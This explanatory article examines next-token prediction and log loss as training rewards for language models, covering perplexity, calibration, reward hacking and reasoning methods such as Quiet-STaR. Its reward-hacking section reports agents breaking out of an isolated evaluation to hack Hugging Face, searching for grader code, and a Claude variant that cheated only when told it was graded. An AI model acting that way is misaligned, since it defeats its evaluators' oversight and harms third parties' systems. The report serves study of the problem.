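# Next-token prediction as a reward signal for language models: how hard it is to game, and what it teaches about the world

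## What next-token prediction is, and what it means to game a reward

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Training then raises the probability the model gives to the token that came next in the text. Since 2024, researchers have also used the accuracy of such predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something itself and is trained to write more of what scores well. Models have learned to cheat many other rewards. Advocates of prediction rewards think this one is much harder to cheat, and that a model can score well on it only by learning how the world works.

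### Tokens, log loss and perplexity

A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are roughly whole words. In other languages they tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the textbook's running example, "So long and thanks for", a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which get almost nothing. To write text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model in the example then assigns 0.77 to "the".

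When the text already exists, the same probabilities can be used to score the model's predictions. The log loss of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the phrase continues "all the fish". The first two probabilities below are the textbook's, and the one for "fish" is invented to complete the sum.

| Next token | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
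| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average of the three losses is 0.59. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 1.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.8 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. Lower perplexity is better, and knowledge lowers it. For example, a model that had learned that *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* is a novel by Douglas Adams, and gave "fish" a probability of 0.90, would have a perplexity of about 1.5.

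The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, more than twice the loss of the whole phrase above, and a token it gave a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true beliefs.

Pretraining repeats this exercise on a very large scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951, in which one player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and the other gives the right answer after each miss. In pretraining, each miss also changes the weights slightly, in the direction that makes the right token more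 probable. Their textbook gives examples of text that a model continues better if it has learned something, such as "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Another example is "The professor said that", where the next word is "he". A model learns to associate professors with "he" the same way it learns the square root, because the loss depends only on which word the text contains.

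Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model given the request "Translate to French: The small dog" continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers therefore train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. This training still uses log loss, computed only on the response tokens.

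### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

In all of the training described so far, the text comes from somewhere else and the model only assigns probabilities to it. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text. It samples a response to a prompt, some procedure turns the response into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes that response more likely if the number was high and less likely if it was low. In its simplest form the rule is:

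change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log probability of the sampled text

The gradient is the direction to move the weights in to make the sampled text more probable. Pretraining moves the weights in the same kind of direction, but it always makes the text more probable, and the text always comes from the training data.

In a school problem that the textbook uses, Herman feeds the birds one cup of seed a day through December, January and February, so he needs 90 cups. If the model samples eight responses, three of them end in 90, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.375. Training then makes each right response more likely, with weight 0.625, and each wrong one less likely, with weight 0.375. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

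Most models now write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. This helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so writing "31 + 31 + 28 = 90" makes "90" a more probable answer. In the example above, the reward depends only on the final number, but training adjusts the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. A response that reached 90 through two errors that cancel out would be reinforced as much as one with sound reasoning.

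The source of the number matters more than anything else in this procedure. One source is human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training favours the kind they preferred, often using a second model trained to imitate their judgments. People reward what looks good to them, or merely what looks better than the alternative. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a widely used dataset, the preferred response includes the false claim that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called "smoothies".

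The other main source is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or running tests that a program must pass. Some checks cover only the form of a response. For example, one prompt in the textbook asks for an essay on aluminium cans with more than 30 sentences and the keywords "waste", "material" and "meal". The check covers the number of sentences and the keywords, but not the quality of the essay.

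### Reward hacking

All of these numbers are proxies for something else that the developers want. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings are proxies for helpful conversation, and passing tests is a proxy for working code. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. A model can do this without any ill will. Goodhart's law is the older and more general observation behind reward hacking, and Jurafsky and Martin quote its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure that follows the goal closely can stop doing so once somebody optimises for it.

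The best-known case dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the agents did this to cheat on the evaluation.

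A month later, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found rising rates of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the grading code, in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training reinforced this cheating.

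The arithmetic of the birdseed example shows how that can happen. On a task that no honest attempt can solve, honest attempts all earn zero and don't change the weights. If one attempt in eight passes by cheating, it gets an upward push with weight 0.875 and is the only attempt in the batch that training makes more likely. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes experimental support for this effect. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, and it then cheated freely on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded.

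Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that "hacking" is the wrong word for this. An automatic check tests only whether the answer is right, so a stolen answer scores as well as an honest one. A model that steals the answer has maximised the function its developers wrote. The fault lies in the function, and Millidge thinks no one can write a flawless one for a complicated task, because no one can foresee every route to a high score. More powerful optimisation makes the problem worse because it finds more of those routes.

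This seems right as an account of training, but it fits the July break-in less well. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had also read online that the grader checked whether a solution used the intended flaw in the software, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra effort did not increase their reward. The agents were maximising a guess about the reward. A badly specified reward can therefore teach models a habit of looking for the grader, and that habit can persist where it no longer increases the reward.

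Current models vary widely in how often they do this. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark that puts agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, the lowest of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

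The rates depend heavily on the scenarios. On a different set of tasks, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 somewhat older models. Cheating also doesn't consistently rise or fall with ability. Rogero collects some studies suggesting that more capable models cheat more and others suggesting that they cheat less. In one set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months before Astra, cheated more often than any other public model tested.

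### Three uses of prediction accuracy

A reward based on prediction is attractive because the text has already been written, or the event will happen whatever the model says, and the score depends on how much probability the model gave to that text or event. But prediction accuracy has three different roles in work on language models, and people often apply an argument that holds for one role to another. The word "fish" in the example above can illustrate all three.

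Pretraining uses accuracy as a training loss on fixed text. When the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.50, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that probability higher next time. The model doesn't write any of the text, so it can't influence the words before "fish" or the fact that "fish" comes next.

With a prediction reward, the model writes a chain of thought before it predicts, perhaps a note that the phrase looks like the title of a novel. If it then gives "fish" a probability of 0.90, the reward is high, and reinforcement learning makes similar notes more likely. Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method from 2025, does this with ordinary text, although it rewards a correct guess rather than a high probability. Other methods replace the next token with the known answer to a question or the outcome of a future event. In each case, the model writes part of the context it predicts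 from, which it could not do in pretraining.

Prediction accuracy can also be used to measure a model's ability without training it. To compare two models, an evaluator takes text that neither was trained on and checks which model gives "fish" the higher probability, or which has the lower perplexity over the whole text. The comparison fails if one model was trained on the text, which is called data contamination. A contaminated score misleads the evaluator but does not by itself change the model, whereas a flaw in a reward affects what the model learns next.

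People who argue for using prediction accuracy as a reward often make two claims. The first is that it is hard to game, because a model can raise its score only by giving more probability to what comes next. The second is that it tracks world-modelling, so a model whose predictions keep improving must be building an internal representation of the things the text describes. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might have no way to cheat and still learn only which words tend to follow which. A reward that calls for knowledge of the world might also be open to gaming, if a model can find an easier way to score well.

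## Why the loss on fixed text is hard to game

The claim that prediction is hard to game is strongest for pretraining, where the model can't change the text it is predicting and a dishonest forecast can't beat an honest one on average. Log loss is therefore a reliable incentive for honest prediction. It is much less reliable as a measure of how capable a model is, and most complaints about perplexity are about this use.

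### Honest probabilities score best

Suppose that after some context the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and nothing in the context helps to tell which. Write p for these true frequencies and q for the probabilities that a model states. The model's expected log loss then splits into two parts:

expected log loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The first part is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true frequencies, and the model can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, because log z is never greater than z − 1. The negative of the divergence, Σ p log (q/p), is therefore never greater than Σ p (q/p − 1), which is at most zero because both sets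 of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q equals p for every token, so the model reaches the lowest expected loss only if it outputs the true probabilities.

In the example, the entropy is 0.673 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), and a model that assigns A a probability of 0.6 has exactly that expected loss. A model that assigns A a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105 when A comes, but 2.303 when B comes. Its expected loss is 0.984, and the extra 0.311 is the divergence.

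Other scores have the same property. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. But log loss is essentially the only proper scoring rule that uses just the probability of what actually came next. This is convenient for text, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and no one could compute a score that needed the probability of each. Scoring token by token also loses nothing, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model that gets every next-token distribution right therefore also gets the distribution over whole texts right.

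Real models only approach this optimum, but there is a good argument that they are well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% of its answers are correct. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and training will probably find such a simple improvement. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths and trivia questions, sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, so a well-calibrated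 model can still have low accuracy.

### What changes when only the right guess counts

Now suppose the model has to name one token, and earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If it names A with probability q, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, when the model always names A.

| Probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
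| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.600 |

Suppose the next token is most often A but is B 40% of the time. A model that always answers A gets the highest reward for correct guesses but the worst possible log loss, because it gives B no probability.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that log loss is equivalent to a reinforcement learning reward for naming the right token, where the reward is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that token. A right token with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100, and one with a probability of 0.90 gets about 1.1. The larger reward exactly makes up for how rarely the model would name the unlikely token. With a flat reward of 1, a model that favours token A seldom names token B, so training seldom reinforces B even where B is right,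 and the model comes to favour A even more.

Experiments on question answering support this, except on the kind of question the model was trained on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then asked it how confident it was. On other kinds of questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.40 in the base model to 0.46. On the kind it had trained on, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

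That improvement seems to come from the rise in accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. A model that claimed to be certain every time and was right 63% of the time would have a gap of 0.37. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues added a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward, the gap on the trained questions shrank to 0.03 and accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.1%.

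Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar divide within one family of models. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on instructions with log loss were both fairly well calibrated. A version further trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, using an objective that is not a proper scoring rule, was much worse calibrated. Exact match can still suit a question with one right answer when the user wants only that answer. But it teaches the model to pick one answer, so a developer who also wants to know how likely the alternatives are has to reward accurate probabilities separately.

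### The answer is already fixed

A proper scoring rule doesn't stop a forecaster from making its forecast come true. This can happen when the forecast is about an event that hasn't happened yet, since people may act on it. In pretraining, the model's predictions can't change the next word of the text, which was probably written years earlier. The essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls this "postdiction" and compares it to guessing the answer at the back of a book.

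Pretraining also scores each position separately and always supplies the real text as context. If a model gives most of its probability to "the" and the text has "all", it still predicts the next word from the text with "all" in it. The model therefore can't steer a text towards passages that are easier to predict. It can prepare for later positions, because it can reuse its calculations from earlier ones. Training may even favour a model that gives up a little accuracy at one position to predict later ones better, but the text stays the same.

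The way pretraining computes its updates gives further protection. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, which reinforces whatever raised the score, and this is how OpenAI's training came to reinforce cheating. Pretraining uses backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affected the loss through the steps of the intended calculation. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* considers a model whose computation happens to corrupt the computer's memory and overwrite the stored answer. Trial and error would keep this trick and refine it. Backpropagation does not follow effects that pass through faulty hardware, so it would be as likely to drop the trick as to keep it, and it would not steadily improve it. The protection is incomplete because corrupted memory could also spoil the calculation of the update.

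The fixed text matters because a model that can choose what it is scored on can game log loss. Damani and colleagues point out that log loss would fail in their set-up, in which the model picks an answer and then states its confidence in it. Suppose the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log loss of the stated confidence. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right could expect at most 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. If it instead gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated zero confidence, its log loss would be zero and so would its reward. The deliberately wrong answer therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever the model is less than about 65% sure of its best answer.

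The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty has an upper limit. With the same 60% chance of being right, the expected total is 0.36, so a model scores higher by trying to answer correctly than by giving an answer that is reliably wrong. Log loss is safe in pretraining partly because the model can't choose an easier question.

### The best score is a match with the data

Strong optimisation pushes a language model towards whatever text scores highest, so it matters which text that is. A learned reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgments, and its scores are guesses for responses unlike the ones people judged. Training a language model against it therefore favours responses that the reward model overrates, and the highest-scoring text may be something nobody wants.

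*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes learned reward models and language-model judges as overconfident, biased by the order of the options and easy to game. But better ones are possible. In the same paper, a small Qwen model trained on maths problems with a judge designed to give calibrated probabilities did as well as one trained on the answer key. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on problems with clear answers.

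Log loss is lowest when a model assigns each text the probability it has in the data, so developers know the best possible result before they start. More optimisation brings the model closer to that result, and no strange output can score better. However, a model that matches its data perfectly also reproduces the data's errors and prejudices, such as the association of professors with "he".

### Memorised text and leaked tests

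This argument is about the distribution that the text comes from, but training uses a finite sample of it, in which most long contexts occur only once. If the context in the A/B example occurred once, followed by B, a model would minimize its training loss by giving B a probability of 1. Its expected loss on new text would then be infinite. Over a whole corpus, the lowest possible training loss is zero, and a model reaches it by memorizing the corpus.

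Memorizing the training text is the closest thing to gaming that pretraining allows. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) estimated the entropy of individual tokens and found that models trained to approach those estimates without going below them did better on new text than models trained without regard to them. A simpler protection is to go through the data only once. The model then predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss works much like a test on unseen text.

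Duplicates weaken the protection that fixed text gives against gaming. If a licence notice appears 10,000 times in a corpus, the model can memorize it from the first copies and predict the later ones almost perfectly. These predictions are correct by the standard of log loss, because the second line of the notice nearly always follows the first in that corpus. But developers don't want the model to lower its loss this way, so they remove duplicates.

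Leaked test data does more harm to measurement. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 nats on a test, and then a tenth of the test gets into its training data and is memorised completely. Its average loss falls to about 1.8 and its perplexity from 7.4 to 6.0, which looks like a substantial improvement. The developers, not the model, choose the training data, and they want good results. Log loss discourages dishonest forecasts, but it doesn't stop developers from training on test data, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

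Testing on text written after training ended is the cleanest remedy for memorisation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, included BBC news articles in their tests because the articles carry dates. But a new corpus may simply be easier to predict. As *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes, a lower loss on a different corpus is not by itself evidence of less memorisation.

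### What an average hides

Perplexity averages over every token, and many tokens are easy. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context gets longer, models become nearly certain about a growing share of the tokens. A mistake on the one token that matters can therefore have little effect on the average.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones to show that a model can be wrong and still have a low loss. If the string is 999 zeros and a final 1, a model that gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001 will copy it wrongly. Yet its average loss is 0.008 and its perplexity is 1.008, close to the perfect scores of 0 and 1. They prove that, for a broad class of current models, if a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and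 with near certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to 1. The training signal from those failures also shrinks towards zero, so the problem affects learning as well as measurement. A similar pattern appeared, with more noise, when they gave the copying task to Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Perplexity has misled people most on long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Most tokens depend mainly on the words just before them, so a model can predict them well without using the rest of the document. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a fix by Fang and colleagues, who compute perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends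 on the distant context. With that change, perplexity tracks performance on long documents again. This suggests that the problem came from averaging over all tokens, not from log loss.

Averages also hide rare failures that matter when a model gets several attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a checker keeps the best. This works only if good responses are not too improbable, so the paper measures how often the model gives a response less than 1/N of its probability in the data. The divergence averages the log of the ratio of the data's probability to the model's, while this measure counts only responses for which the ratio exceeds N. In a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept improving during training while this measure could get worse, making the model less suited to best-of-N sampling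 even as its average predictions improved.

Overconfidence can also give a more accurate model a worse perplexity. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always states a probability of 0.8 for its answer. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model is right 90% of the time but always states 0.999, and its average loss is 0.69. I would not call this a defect of the scoring rule, because the second model's probabilities are worse, but a user who sees only the top answer would prefer the second model.

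Veličković and colleagues compared loss with accuracy in a model trained to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower loss closely tracked higher accuracy across saved versions of the model (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

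### Comparing one model with another

The calculations so far compare forecasts of the same tokens, but developers cut text into tokens in different ways, so their models' perplexities are not comparable. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 256 tokens has a far lower perplexity than one that does the same over 50,000, although neither has learned anything. Perplexity can even be lower on text in a script that is new to the tokenizer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes how such text breaks into many small pieces, which spreads the loss over more tokens.

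The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) therefore treats the result, bits per byte, as directly comparable. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but a higher loss on each, and the two effects don't cancel out. Among untrained models on English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. On a standard multiple-choice test, untrained models ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte while their accuracy stayed at 22.95%.

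Schaeffer and Koyejo still accept that bits per byte gives the same score to identical predictions and its best score only to the true distribution. It is therefore a sound measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text. But it can't isolate what the model has learned, and they prove that no metric with those two properties can also score all untrained models equally.

Among 85 trained models that shared an architecture and training documents but used different tokenizers, bits per byte correlated only weakly with test scores: −0.30 for a set of school maths problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test. (A useful measure would be close to −1.) This is partly because log loss measures more than the choice of answer. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is "breathing mask", part of the loss depends on how likely the model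 thought it was that the reply would be one of the listed options at all. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected that part, which has no influence on accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report a more favourable result, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they are trained on the same data, even with different tokenizers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this result. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 85 models were similar in size and their test scores differed by only 1.2 to 2.4 times the noise between runs. Loss can track ability closely from small models to large ones and still be a poor way to choose between models of nearly equal ability. Noise can't be the full explanation, however, because the grammar test had the least noise and the weakest correlation.

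Perplexity is a less reliable guide when models differ in training data or method. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model in all 1,225 possible pairs. Perplexity picked the variant that did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is worse than chance. Some of the variants had trained on other objectives, such as filling in gaps in a text, which put them at a disadvantage on next-token perplexity. The result is therefore little evidence about models that all trained on next-token prediction, but it is a reason to be wary of using perplexity to choose between training methods.

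Wu and colleagues ran a related test with several modified versions of log loss. Their models reached similar perplexities, but those that concentrated their probability more sharply did better after reinforcement learning on maths. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that lower perplexity does not always bring better results on tasks, and that the relation can change with the training data, the test data or the task.

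### The unknown floor

Even a fair comparison doesn't show how much there is still to learn, because we can measure only the total expected loss. That total is the text's entropy, or real unpredictability, plus the divergence of the model's predictions from the true probabilities. A loss of 2.0 nats might be 1.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, or 1.0 of each. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the divergence in general, because that would require knowing the true probabilities of the text.

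The entropy of English is therefore still unknown. Shannon thought that the uncertainty about the next character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues ran four language models on web text and found the loss still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Each of these losses is only an upper bound on the entropy. The loss on poems was higher than on web pages or Wikipedia, and it did seem to level off. Poems may be less predictable, or the models may have seen fewer of them, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

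*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports a loss of 0.334 nats per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model it tested on recent text. It estimates the lowest achievable loss at 0.317, using a curve fitted to many models. If that is right, only about 5% of the model's loss is avoidable. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.25, about a quarter would be. The model's loss is the same in both cases, so absolute loss can't be used to measure how much a model understands.

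### From scoring text to writing it

Even if the loss on existing text is hard to game, it doesn't measure how a model behaves when it writes, because the model's own tokens then become part of the context, which never happens in pretraining. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is only 0.001 nats per token, but if it samples its output, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error. After an error, it has to continue from text that may be unlike anything in its training data, and pretraining gave it no direct practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

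Log loss also penalizes a model much more for giving real text a low probability than for producing nonsense. Suppose a program writes noise 99% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as a perfect model would. It gives every real text at least a hundredth of the probability that the perfect model does, so its total loss on that text is at most 4.6 nats higher. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds less than 0.005 nats per token, even though 99% of the texts the program writes are worthless. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Theis and colleagues, which showed that a model can have good likelihoods and still produce poor samples in this way. They also cite Holtzman and colleagues, who got better writing from language models by sampling only from the more likely tokens, thus departing from the probabilities learned in training.

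The loss also cannot show whether a model has acquired goals of its own, because two models that assign the same probabilities to every text in a test can still behave differently on a prompt unlike any of those texts.

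## Rewarding thoughts that help predict ordinary text

A web page includes little of the thinking behind it. A proof skips steps, and a conversation depends on what each speaker thinks the other knows. A model that worked out these missing parts before each prediction should predict better. Pretraining can't teach this directly, because log loss only scores existing text, and no one has written down the reasoning between two words of a web page. Researchers therefore have the model write several candidate thoughts. They check how well it predicts the real text after each one, then use reinforcement learning to make the more useful thoughts more likely.

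A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing a thought lets it split a hard prediction into easier steps, just as writing out "31 + 31 + 28" helped with the birdseed problem. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) points out that thoughts wouldn't help a perfect language model, which would already give every token its true probability.

### Quiet-STaR

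Quiet-STaR builds on STaR, an earlier method in which a model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Question sets cover only some kinds of reasoning, so Zelikman and colleagues used ordinary web text instead. They trained the base model Mistral 7B, mostly on pages with a lot of mathematics.

After every token of a passage, the model writes short thoughts, each between two special markers. It predicts the next few tokens both with and without the thought, and a small added network decides how much weight each prediction gets. This helps early in training, when the thoughts are poor and would otherwise make the predictions worse. The reward compares each thought with the others written at the same place:

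reward = log probability of the next few real tokens after this thought − average of the same quantity over all the thoughts

Suppose three thoughts lead to log probabilities of −2, −3 and −4 for the real continuation. Subtracting their average gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they ignored negative rewards, so training would make only the first thought more likely. They score each thought on several tokens because a thought about the right topic may not help predict the next word, which could be "the", but may help predict the word after it.

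After the words "magnesium nitride can be" in one passage, the model began writing out the reaction that forms magnesium nitride in its thought, which helped it predict that the text would go on to describe heating the metal. Other helpful thoughts were little more than drafts of the continuation. For example, the model wrote "to be the more difficult" just before the text continued with "trickiest for students".

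After this training, Mistral's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on a set of school maths problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense, although it had trained on neither. Training on more general web text helped less, raising the scores to 8.1% and 42.6%. The maths scores are low because the model had to answer at once, without written working. When it could write out its working and its final answer was chosen by majority vote over eight attempts, quiet thoughts raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7% on a sample of 128 maths problems.

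The model barely improved at predicting the average token. The gains were concentrated on difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem a proof uses next. Most tokens are easy, like the ending of "the person is run-", and a good model can predict them with hardly any thinking. Quiet-STaR still writes thoughts at every position, which takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces this computation by training in stages until the model can predict without writing the thoughts.

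### Treating the web as a set of checkable problems

In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (July 2025), Jack Morris argues for a much larger version of this idea. He begins with how narrow reinforcement learning was at the time. Models learned to reason on problems whose answers could be checked automatically, mostly in maths, code and science, and training runs lasted a few thousand steps at most. Extending this to other skills would mean building new tasks and a new checker for each skill.

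But next-token predictions can already be checked against the real text. Morris sees no basic difference between this and checking a model's answer against an answer key. If that's right, the whole web can serve as training data for reasoning. Morris proposes letting the model think before a stretch of text, then basing its reward on its log loss on that text.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that a maths problem has a definite answer, while a sentence can continue in many valid ways, so the next token is only a proxy for good reasoning. This seems right, and it matters most when the reward is all or nothing. If the next word is "large" and the model's reasoning leads it to predict "big", an exact-match reward gives no credit, while log loss still gives credit for the probability the model assigned to "large". Morris anticipated part of the problem, noting that some tokens are too easy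 to need reasoning and others can't be predicted however much the model reasons.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), working with Microsoft Research, published Reinforcement Pre-Training a month before Morris's post. Their method uses an all-or-nothing reward. They took 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions and turned positions in these texts into questions about what comes next.

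They first ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text and kept only the positions where it was uncertain about the next token. A model learns nothing from easy tokens under this reward, because its weights don't change when every response in a batch is right, just as they didn't when every response was wrong in the birdseed example.

At each remaining position, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses, each with a chain of thought and a final prediction. The reward was 1 if the prediction exactly matched the beginning of the real continuation and stopped at the end of one of the continuation's tokens, and 0 otherwise.

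For example, one text reads "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The prediction "size" earns 1, and so does "size and". "Strength" earns 0, although it makes sense. If "size" is a single token, "si" also earns 0, because it stops in the middle of the token. If predictions didn't have to end where a token ends, a model could earn the reward by guessing only the first letter.

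Over the 1,000 steps of the main run, the model wrote about two million responses to predict text at about 256,000 positions, 256 per step. Dong and colleagues then tested it on 200 held-out samples. They sorted positions by how uncertain the starting model was, with a higher threshold for each level of difficulty, so the "easy" set also contains the medium and hard positions.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
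|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The trained model predicted the next token correctly about 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the starting model did without reasoning. It was as accurate as a model more than twice its size that predicted without reasoning.

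Much of the rise from 3.31% to 45.11% probably came from the model learning what the task was. The starting model had learned to reason about problems, not to guess the next fragment of a document. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With Dong and colleagues' best wording, at least one of the model's eight attempts was right at 19% of positions. With the wording they used for training, that figure was only 8.5%, so at first the model had nothing to learn from at more than nine positions in ten.

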